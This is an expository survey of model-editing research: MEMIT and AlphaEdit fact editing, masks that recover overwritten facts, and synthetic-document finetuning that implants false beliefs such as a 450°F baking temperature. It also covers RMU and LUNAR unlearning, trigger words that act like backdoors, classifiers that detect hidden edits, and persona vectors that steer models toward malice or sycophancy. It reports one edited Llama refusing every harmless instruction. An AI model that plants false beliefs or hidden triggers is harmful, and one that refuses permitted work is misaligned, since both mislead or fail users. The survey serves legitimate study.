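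Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain why larger weights do harm. They used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, and the norm of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold. Matrices with larger norms add longer vectors to the residual stream. Editing raised the layer 8 MLP's share of the total length of all the vectors that the layers add from about 1% to almost 40%, and the five edited layers together then contributed 85%. These layers could then override information from the rest of the model, which helped it produce the new facts but harmed its other abilities. The Eiffel Tower Llama failed in a similar way when the researcher made the steering vector too long for the hidden state, although here the excess length built up over many edits.

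MEMIT also gave the new facts unnaturally high probabilities. Its edited answers averaged 77% in Llama 3 8B, while the unedited model gave the correct answer an average of 49% for facts it could already recall. Gupta and colleagues therefore stopped the search for each value vector as soon as the new answer became the most likely one. They also penalised the distance between the edited and original matrices, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix inside the brackets of MEMIT's formula. The combined method, ENCORE, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with no noticeable loss on six general tests, including MMLU. On similar subjects, however, the edited model preferred the right answer in only 60% of cases.

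### AlphaEdit's projection

Rather than limit the size of an edit, AlphaEdit restricts its direction. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collected keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and looked for directions that those keys do not use. These directions make up the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an edit that lies in the null space and removes the rest, so that PK₀ = 0. If Δ is the weight change, then

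(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In theory, the edited matrix gives the same output as before for every key in K₀. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's fluency score was 622, close to the unedited model's 635, while ROME scored 449 and MEMIT 437. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with about 65% for ROME and MEMIT. But its score on similar subjects still fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%.

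The gap between the proof and the results probably has two causes. First, the proof covers only the sampled keys, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit computes the null space once, from a fixed sample. Second, real keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, and AlphaEdit treats a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. Each edit can therefore disturb old knowledge slightly, and the errors add up. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this disturbance in Llama 3 8B and found that it grew over successive edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. In the 10,000-edit test by Gupta and colleagues, the norm of AlphaEdit's matrices doubled, and its score on similar subjects fell to 53%, close to chance.

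Newer repairs limit the size of the edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which growth in the norms leads to further growth, and breaks it by tying the length of each new value vector to a reference length from the original model. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several methods that survive long series of edits all include the same normalisation step, which bounds the updates and reduces interference between them.

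### The old fact under the new one

In the formulas, an edit overwrites an entry in a lookup table. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues tested whether the old fact is actually gone. They took 3,000 ROME edits, each made to a separate copy of a model, and trained one mask for all of them. The mask assigns each weight in the edited matrix a one, which keeps the weight, or a zero, which deletes it. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, deleted few weights and kept the model's other behaviour close to normal.

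On GPT-2 XL, a mask that zeroed 10% of the edited matrix restored the model's preference for the original answer in 82% of 1,700 ROME edits not used to train the mask. For MEMIT, a mask that zeroed 4.5% of one edited layer did so in 74% of edits not used in training. The same zeros worked for facts outside the training set, including 77% of ROME edits involving kinds of fact absent from that set, so the mask can't have stored the answers, and the original facts must have survived somewhere in the model.

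Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to attention. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the unedited layer had pushed towards the original one. Attention in later layers then amplified this signal, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. Applying the mask removed the excess attention. When the team kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still worked without the masked weights, so the team's claim that these weights are necessary for editing is too strong.

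They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. ROME's figures are averages over models with one edit each, while MEMIT's are for a model with 1,000 edits.

| Model | Method | Before editing | After editing | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ROME | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MEMIT | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
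| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

On GPT-2 XL, a thousand MEMIT edits did far less harm than one average ROME edit. ROME's average also hides large differences between edits. One raised perplexity to about 21.8 million, and the mask brought it back to 55. The average of 44.51 can't include that case, which alone would have pushed the mean of 3,000 edits above 7,000. MEMIT's near-perfect result doesn't carry over to Llama, where perplexity rose by 14%. And even where MEMIT left perplexity almost unchanged, the mask could still recover most of the old facts, so fluent output is poor evidence that an edit has replaced what the model knew. (The same doubt applies to unlearning, which can leave traces of the subject it was meant to remove.)

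### How deep an implanted fact goes

A fact that a model learned in training affects more than its answer to one question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether implanted facts affect a model as broadly. They call this "belief depth" and judge it by whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged and represents it internally as it does true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

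The team compared AlphaEdit with two other methods. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that Claude had written for each fact. The second was synthetic document finetuning. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted, and the team trained the target model on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

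To test whether the cake fact spread, the team asked the models for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the system prompt or trained on the documents usually gave answers that fitted the false fact. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, and often picked up only one aspect of it. AlphaEdit belongs to the same family as ROME, whose design suggests a reason. An edit of this kind acts when the model processes a particular subject, and a question about bakery budgets may never produce the key that triggers it. For the same reason, Meng and colleagues needed separate edits for "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and for its reverse, which starts from the city.

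The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it takes facts as short statements about a subject. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories with supporting detail, so they had to split each one into single-sentence claims for AlphaEdit, while the document method could use the full story thousands of times. Their result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a connected set of claims, but it is weaker evidence about how well AlphaEdit makes small corrections, such as changing a chief executive's name.

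The team also tested the models under pressure. They told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Putting the fact in the system prompt failed here too, and only the document-trained models usually stayed consistent with it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one example, a document-trained Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F.

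Document training also had limits. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The team also trained classifiers on the hidden states of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to distinguish implanted false facts from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Catching a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model treats it as false, since the classifier may be detecting the style of the synthetic documents.

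The document method can also produce an artifact much like Golden Gate Claude's. In early versions, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when asked unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding the ordinary web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag, which the model saw during training but did not learn to produce.

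## Removing a subject by redirecting hidden states

ROME and MEMIT replace one answer with another. Unlearning aims to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as the engineering of dangerous viruses, while keeping the rest of biology. Developers usually train models to refuse questions on such subjects, but a clever prompt can get around a refusal. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it. Several unlearning methods train the model to produce different hidden states for text on the unwanted subject, and the researcher has to choose what the new states should be. That choice often has little effect on how much the model forgets, but a large effect on how it behaves afterwards.

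### A random target

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these methods, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with WMDP, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The test serves as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A successful edit lowers the WMDP score to about that level without changing the MMLU score.

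RMU fine-tunes the model on a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h_new − cu‖² on unwanted text + α‖h_new − h_old‖² on other text

Here h_old is the hidden state at one chosen layer of the original model, and h_new is the hidden state at the same layer of the model in training. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets the length of the target, cu. The forget loss pulls hidden states for text on the unwanted subject towards cu. These texts were biology papers and computer-security documents from GitHub. The retain loss, weighted by α, keeps hidden states for Wikipedia text close to their original values. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

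RMU trains the hidden states of all tokens in unwanted text towards the same target, whereas adding a vector would preserve the differences between them. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, adding 10u to the hidden states (3, 4) and (−2, 4) from the first section's table gives (9, 12) and (4, 12), which are still 5 apart. RMU instead trains both towards 10u, which is (6, 8). This is like clamping the whole hidden state instead of one component. If training fully succeeded, the later layers could no longer distinguish between words about the subject.

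An early version of the paper used a more meaningful target, built from two prompts. The team took the hidden state for "You are a novice at" a topic, such as penetration testing, and subtracted the one for "You are an expert at" it. They then trained the model so that its hidden states on unwanted text moved in the direction of the difference, and argued that this was more precise than using a generic direction. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the computer-security ones, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The later version replaced the prompts with a random vector, and the method still worked.

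The direction therefore can't matter much for forgetting. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li's team suggested RMU works by making hidden states on the unwanted subject longer, which would drown out the information in them. But the random vector must stay the same throughout training. When Dang's team drew a new one at every step, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5%. Random directions average out to zero, so the best response to a constantly changing target is to leave the hidden state unchanged.

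It is less clear whether the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answers from the edited model's hidden states, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. But the researchers conceded that editing three layers may hide knowledge more than remove it. Similarly, a mask could bring back the old facts that ROME's edits had replaced.

### Gibberish and wider damage

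The later layers never received anything like cu during the model's original training, and the edited model can write nonsense on the removed subject. Li and colleagues tested the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B with one biology question and one computer-security question. The edited model still produced gibberish after more than seven hours of automated attempts to get an answer.

Circuit breakers, a related training method, can produce similar output. Andy Zou and colleagues described it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). On harmful replies, its loss penalises any remaining similarity in direction between the new hidden state and the original one, without setting a target for the new state. A second term keeps hidden states for ordinary text close to their original values. A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer and then break into nonsense.

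RMU also damages neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues found that scores on MMLU's college biology and college computer science questions held up, but scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain loss is computed on Wikipedia text, which contains few examples of harmless virology. The team had collected biology and security texts to use as retain data, but found that RMU's predecessor worked better when the retained text was quite different from the unwanted text.

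The damage can extend to tasks unrelated to the removed subject. Dang and colleagues edited Mistral-7B, another small open model, with a close relative of RMU that adds a random vector to the original hidden state instead of replacing it. They asked the model to label film reviews as positive or negative. On positive reviews, the original model always gave one of the two labels, while the edited one gave neither 93.2% of the time. Its MMLU score had dropped from 59.6% to 51.3%, a clear loss but too small to suggest that the model had almost stopped doing a simple task. The collapse isn't inevitable, since another copy of Mistral-7B, also edited with a random vector, gave neither label for only 0.5% of negative reviews.

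Results also vary between models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested RMU on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their score multiplies how much a model has forgotten by how much general knowledge it has kept, after rescaling both so that guessing counts as knowing nothing. A model that gets 58% on MMLU would score about 0.44 if it forgot the target subject perfectly and suffered no other harm. The unedited models scored between 0.27 and 0.30. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but it left the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B unchanged and changed Olmo 3 7B's by only 0.01. A variant that adapts c to the length of the original hidden state scored 0.00 on Mistral-7B because the model's general knowledge had fallen to about the level of guessing.

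The weight α may be part of the problem, since its best value varied widely between models and datasets. In a separate method for reducing toxic language, Atil and colleagues let training set α automatically, and it ended up at 0.41 for Olmo and 78 for Mistral. RMU's kind of target lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. The team found that the direction for toxicity changes from layer to layer, so editing a single layer probably misses most of it.

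### One word in a harmless question

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, an earlier study by Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), shows that a single term can lower an unlearned model's accuracy. They took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The name is common in the biology text used for unlearning. Zephyr-7B's accuracy was 19% lower than the original model's after RMU, and 30% lower after the variant that adapts c, even though such an out-of-place option should make most questions easier, if anything.

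Methods that don't set a target for hidden states did worse on average, so the fragility isn't limited to RMU. Six versions of preference optimisation, which trains a model to assign lower probability to unwanted answers, lowered accuracy by 28% to 58%. These seem to be relative losses. If the original model scored about 58%, as it does on the normal test, the worst method left it at about 24%, no better than guessing.

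The team compares the effect to a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. Training with the forget loss moves the hidden states of words common in virus papers close to cu, and the loss doesn't limit this to dangerous uses of those words. When one of them appears in a harmless question, its hidden state also moves towards cu. Attention can then carry the disturbance to later tokens, including the one where the model picks its answer.

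If this account is right, a longer target should make the problem worse. The team edited Zephyr-7B at layer 7 with a range of values for c, and accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as c rose. Edits at deeper layers need a larger c for the same forgetting, which is a reason to edit earlier layers.

Their remedy adds a little random noise to the hidden states that serve as targets in the retain loss, which should make the model less sensitive to small disturbances. This recovered about 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 82% for the adaptive variant, with WMDP and MMLU scores roughly unchanged. Too much noise lowered accuracy again. The method's mathematical guarantee is weak because, under the team's assumptions, the probability that the noise cancels a trigger word's effect on a prediction is always below one half.

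### Aiming for "I don't know"

Redirecting hidden states towards a random vector leaves the later layers with nothing they can use. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead redirects them to a region that the later layers already handle well, where the model responds that it can't answer. The steering vector, r, is the difference between the mean hidden state on reference prompts, which the model already declines to answer, and the mean on unwanted prompts. The forget loss trains hidden states on unwanted prompts towards h_old + r, where h_old is the original hidden state, and the retain loss keeps hidden states on other prompts close to their original values.

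Some of the reference prompts were harmful requests, and others were questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. GPT-4 wrote 200 of these questions. LUNAR normally changes a single matrix, of the same kind that ROME edits. The best new matrix can be calculated exactly using least squares, much as in MEMIT, but the team used ordinary training because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation.

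They also had to choose the layer carefully. One existing way to check for refusals is to measure how likely the reply is to begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", but the team found that this could favour edits that made the model repeat "I". Instead, they scored replies by their similarity to a sample apology for not having the information, minus their similarity to refusals on grounds such as danger or ethics. Without that subtraction, a model redirected towards its response to harmful requests might call a question about a business contract unethical.

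To compare methods, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented contracts between fictional companies and then used each method to remove some of them. The table shows the replies when they asked for the effective date of one removed contract. The true answer was 06-02-1998.

| Method | Reply |
|---|---|
| Retraining without the contract | 05-09-2002 |
| Gradient ascent | 06-03-2007 |
| Gradient difference | 06-03-2007 |
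| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original | 06-02-1998 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 05-09-2019 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | "I'm not sure what you're asking." |
| LUNAR | "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract", followed by the companies' names |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the right answer less likely, and NPO is a gentler version of the same idea. Neither trains the model to give a different response, so it makes up another date, an artifact that a coherence score would not catch. DPO produced a refusal, but it suggests the question was unclear. Only LUNAR's reply makes clear what the model can't supply.

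Researchers traditionally define perfect unlearning as behaving like a model that never saw the removed data. The retrained model in the first row is such a model, and it made up a date, so by this standard LUNAR's answer is itself an artifact. Shen and colleagues favour a different standard, controllability, which requires an unlearned model to state plainly that it can't answer, in a reply that fits the question. This is clearly better for a user than an invented date, although it may also reveal that someone has removed something.

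On the contract data, LUNAR's replies had a similarity of 0.677 to a set of good refusals, compared with 0.524 for DPO and under 0.4 for the other methods. This measure favours LUNAR, because the team used a similar measure to choose LUNAR's layer. The team also combined forgetting and retention in a single error score (lower is better), on which LUNAR scored 7.8 and DPO, the next best, scored 22.8. On a second dataset, about invented authors, LUNAR and DPO were practically tied at 14.9 and 15.2, partly because the score counts words shared with the removed answer, and LUNAR's refusals repeat words from the question.

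These tests didn't include RMU, and they involved small sets of facts instead of a whole field like virology. They show that a hidden-state target can produce a sensible refusal, but not that LUNAR could replace RMU for removing dangerous knowledge. LUNAR also depends on the model having a good refusal to redirect to, and Shen and colleagues found that these refusals are less reliable in models fine-tuned on new data.

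### Aiming at a concept

The target can also represent a concept unrelated to forgetting. Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models to move their hidden states on dangerous biology and computer-security text towards h_old + cv, where v is the direction of a concept such as truthfulness. To find v, they trained a simple classifier to separate two sets of prompts and used its weights as the direction. For comparison, they replaced v with a random vector, which is very unlikely to align with a concept by chance. By their formula, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction in a 4,096-dimensional space lies between −0.05 and 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time.

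They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They used half of its open-ended questions to find v. The table gives results on the multiple-choice version, scored in two ways, all in percent.

| Model | Target | TruthfulQA, one right answer | TruthfulQA, several right answers | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | No edit | 39.0 | 55.0 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
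| Zephyr-7B | Random | 38.4 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Truthfulness | 44.9 | 62.3 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B | No edit | 28.2 | 42.6 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 28.6 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 25.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | 34.1 | 49.9 | 53.0 | 25.0 |

Both kinds of target reduced accuracy on WMDP to near chance, but only the truthfulness target made the models noticeably more truthful. Most of the drop in MMLU accuracy also occurred with a random target, so that part of the drop comes from the unlearning rather than from the concept.

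For sentiment, the team used directions from negative to positive and from positive to negative. They tested the models on film reviews whose sentiment was the opposite of the target.

| Model | Reviews | Target | Wrong label | Neither label | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Negative | No edit | 13.3 | 4.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | Negative | Random | 16.8 | 6.1 | 55.8 | 25.4 |
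| Zephyr-7B | Negative | Positive sentiment | 44.9 | 11.2 | 54.8 | 26.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Positive | No edit | 4.3 | 4.1 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | Positive | Random | 1.8 | 4.7 | 52.7 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Positive | Negative sentiment | 26.5 | 4.1 | 52.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Negative | No edit | 3.7 | 0.1 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Negative | Random | 5.6 | 0.5 | 55.9 | 25.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Negative | Positive sentiment | 32.5 | 12.1 | 54.5 | 25.8 |
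| Mistral-7B | Positive | No edit | 10.2 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Positive | Random | 0.7 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Positive | Negative sentiment | 62.8 | 1.2 | 51.2 | 26.7 |

In every case the errors moved in the direction of the target. For example, Zephyr-7B called 44.9% of negative reviews positive with a positive target, compared with 16.8% with a random target. With a negative target, Mistral-7B called 62.8% of positive reviews negative, compared with 10.2% for the original model. The random target can't serve as the comparison here because the copy of Mistral-7B edited with it had stopped giving labels.

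The unwanted texts included no film reviews, so a concept that the training attached to viruses and hacking had spread to unrelated tasks. The retain loss only protects text like Wikipedia's, and a request to label a review looks quite different, which is probably why the loss didn't prevent the shift. In effect, the unlearned model is also permanently steered, but steering alone doesn't have the same result. When the team added the truthfulness vector while the original model ran, TruthfulQA scores rose, but WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together.

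In the most extreme case, unlearning towards a refusal direction made Llama 3 8B refuse 100% of a set of harmless instructions, up from 3.8% before the edit. With a random target, it refused 4.8%. The two edited models scored 62.5% and 62.7% on MMLU, so their scores gave no sign that the first model had become useless.

Some of these side effects could be useful. When a prompt named a country without saying what to do with it, Zephyr-7B gave the capital 24.6% of the time. After unlearning towards a direction for that instruction, it did so 69.0% of the time. The same edit cut the model's score at supplying opposites from 6.1% to zero, and an edit towards the direction for opposites cut the score on capitals to 8.4%, although Dang and colleagues describe unrelated tasks as unaffected. A random target also lowered the capitals score, to 11.2%, so at least some of the harm comes from unlearning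 in general.

### Traces on unrelated prompts

An unlearned model can reveal the edit by answering questions about the removed subject with gibberish or an odd refusal. On other subjects, its text usually looks normal. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to original and unlearned copies of a model and trained small neural networks to tell the two apart. These classifiers used either the text of the replies or the pre-logit activations, the last hidden states before the model turns them into a score for each word. A classifier could detect the edit with over 90% accuracy even from prompts unrelated to the removed subject, and larger models were easier to detect.

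The two kinds of evidence give very different results, which the headline figure doesn't show. The table shows results for RMU, with 50% equivalent to guessing. The text figures are for answers to MMLU questions and come from PaperNotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper. The last column comes from a leaderboard, Wizwand's *rmu unlearning detection*. Its figures aren't labelled with the signal or prompts used, but they are probably for activations.

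| Model | Text | Probably activations |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 54% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | – | 99.5% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% | 99.9% |

NPO was much easier to detect from the model's output text than RMU. On Zephyr-7B, where RMU left almost no sign in the text, NPO was identified with 99–100% accuracy on every set of prompts. NPO directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text, which changes the model's output in general. RMU instead acts on a few middle layers, and its retain loss keeps hidden states on other text close to the originals.

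The small shift that remains can easily disappear when the model picks a word. Suppose the original model gives its two most likely next words probabilities of 62% and 21%, and the edited one gives them 60% and 22%. If the software always takes the most likely word, both models produce the same text. The activations contain the exact numbers, so a classifier can detect a shift this small if it recurs across many prompts.

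A poster by Chen and colleagues shows where the shift occurs by projecting the activations onto the direction along which they varied most. After NPO, the values at the final layer were visibly displaced. After RMU, the final layer showed no such displacement, but layer 13 of Yi-34B did. In Zephyr-7B, according to PaperNotes, the shift appears at layer 7, one of the places where RMU had changed the weights. By the final layer, the difference no longer lies along one main direction, so it doesn't show up in a plot of that direction. A small neural network can still detect it by combining many directions nonlinearly.

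Unlearning may be easier to detect from the text of larger models because the shift is present in more of their layers. Even so, a human reader may not notice it. In one example, the original and unlearned copies of Yi-34B both answered a question about clustering algorithms correctly and gave plausible explanations, although a classifier could identify the unlearned copy from text about 96% of the time.

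A classifier that detects unlearning must be trained on examples from both the original model and an unlearned copy, and those examples must cover ordinary subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, a text classifier trained only on replies about the removed subject scored 95.5% on that subject but 51.8% on MMLU questions. Classifiers trained on Llama also transferred poorly to other models.

A classifier can separate unlearned models from originals with high accuracy without detecting anything specific to unlearning. Pletenev's watermark classifiers mostly detected that someone had steered the model, regardless of what the steering direction represented. Ordinary fine-tuning also shifts hidden states, so a classifier trained only on originals and unlearned copies might misclassify a model fine-tuned on recipes as unlearned.

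## Changing a model's character with persona vectors

Unlearning towards a refusal direction changed Llama 3 8B's character as a side effect, making it refuse every harmless instruction. Persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, malice or humour, change a model's character deliberately. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 through the Anthropic Fellows Program. It needs only a written description of the trait, but strengthening a trait this way often ruins the text the model produces. Later studies have tried to limit the damage by applying the vector during training, by steering a few parts of one layer, or by editing hidden states only when they leave a set range.

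### From a description to a vector

The researcher starts with a trait and a short definition of it. A language model turns the definition into five pairs of system prompts and a set of questions. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other discourages it. As Izawa and colleagues describe the procedure, the model being studied answers 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies. The persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states on the two kinds of reply, and subtracting it instead of adding it weakens the trait. (Anthropic researchers have found similar vectors for emotions in Claude.)

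The discouraging prompts are often instructions to show the opposite of the trait, even though they are called neutral. For humour, Izawa and colleagues list a prompt to use jokes and puns, paired with one to avoid "any attempts at humor". The vector therefore runs from forced seriousness to forced comedy, with ordinary replies somewhere in between. The prompts for a passionate persona also differ in style, with one side allowing exclamation marks and the other forbidding them, so punctuation becomes part of that vector.

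A trait description doesn't always produce a usable vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For malice, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the malicious examples, so there was nothing to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned copy of the model worked in the original, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning.

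Steering also had little effect on traits the models already showed. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, scored at least 70 out of 100 before steering. The strongest steering raised them by only 3.8 points on average in Qwen3-8B, compared with 21.4 for general traits such as sarcasm. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a trait that starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points.

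Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once to Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. For some pairs, both traits came out much weaker, but only when the model normally showed neither trait strongly.

### Steering after training and during it

Fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident. A model trained on facts it didn't know may also learn to state things it is unsure of. One remedy is to fine-tune as usual and then subtract the hallucination vector whenever the model runs. Chen and Arditi's team proposed another, preventative steering, in which the researcher adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

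Adding the unwanted trait sounds like the wrong way round. Suppose the training data push hidden states 3 units along the hallucination vector. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change to supply all 3 units, and the finished model keeps them. If the researcher supplies the 3 units by hand, the weights have no reason to change in that direction. Removing the vector after training then leaves the model with about as much of the trait as it had before. (Real training is messier, since the weights can respond to the added vector in other ways too.)

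The team compared the two remedies in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They collected 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, wrote each one as 20 question-and-answer conversations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. They then looked for the steering strength that brought the hallucination score back to about 20 out of 100, its level before fine-tuning.

| Model | Steering strength | Hallucination score | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
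|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 20 | about 6% | – |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | – | raised | 93% | – |
| Steered after fine-tuning | 2.0 | about 20 | 37% | substantially lower |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 1.25 | about 20 | 79% | preserved |

Steering during training was clearly better here. Both methods removed the added hallucination, but steering after training also made the model lose more than half of what it had just learned. This is probably because the hallucination vector partly represents a tendency to state unfamiliar things, which the model needs to repeat a new fact. Subtracting the vector after training gives the model no chance to adapt, whereas during training it can still learn the facts while the vector is present.

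The team didn't measure coherence in this test, so the results don't show whether either model wrote worse prose, and neither does a steady MMLU score.

The researchers also tried preventative steering on harmless data, using ordinary medical answers and answers the model had written itself. Normal training on either set did not make the model more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With preventative steering, malice stayed near zero, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

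The simple account above predicts this. If the data don't push towards the trait and the researcher adds 3 units of it, training has to cancel those 3 units, and the finished model has less of the trait than it started with. The team treats the result as reassuring, but it is still a change in behaviour that nobody requested. A model can get a hallucination score near zero by declining questions it could have answered, and MMLU would probably not reveal that, because every question requires a letter as the answer.

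### Amplifying and suppressing a trait

In March 2026, Izawa and colleagues tested how much coherence models lose when they are deliberately steered toward a trait. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", which expects to fail. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, following the scoring method of the original persona vectors work.

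In both models and for all six personas, coherence fell at lower steering strengths and more steeply when the team amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to how unusual the resulting text is. Amplifying malice moves the model towards text it rarely produces, whereas suppressing malice moves it towards its usual polite replies. Suppression also reduces coherence if the steering continues after the model has lost the trait.

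The next table gives scores for individual replies from Qwen2.5-7B. The system prompt already specified the persona, and the team also added the vector. The humorous reply is about recycling household items, and the loser reply is advice for someone who missed a deadline.

| Strength | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
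| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At a strength of 1, the humorous reply gained about 3 points of humour and lost 33 points of coherence. By a strength of 2.5, it was mostly the word "like" and was less funny than the unsteered reply. The prompt alone had given the loser persona a score of only 53.8, which left more room to increase it. This persona's coherence also fell more slowly, and its replies became rambling and full of "you know" before they stopped making sense.

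*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many personas at steering strengths from 1 to 20. The trait usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A minority of traits, mostly involving formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

Standard tests were poor indicators of the loss of coherence. MMLU scores hardly changed. Izawa and colleagues also measured perplexity and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster in one. On Llama, perplexity rose mainly when the team amplified a trait, which roughly matched the loss of coherence. IFEval scores fell modestly, and only at strengths where the prose had already deteriorated. IFEval checks requirements that a program can verify, such as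 a minimum length, and a rambling reply can still meet them.

These findings depend on the judge model. Three people compared pairs of replies and agreed with its coherence ranking 91.7% of the time. But the team had chosen pairs in which one reply scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so the check doesn't show that the judge can detect small losses of coherence. The raters also noticed that incoherent replies often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas.

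### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that these losses came from steering in the shared residual stream, so they looked for where the persona first appears.

Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which read from earlier tokens independently. The layer multiplies each head's output o_i by a matrix W_i and adds up the results. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of the persona vector changed abruptly after the attention step in layer 20 and then stayed almost constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at layer 14. The team then scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the persona:

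score_i = (W_i f_i) · f_attention

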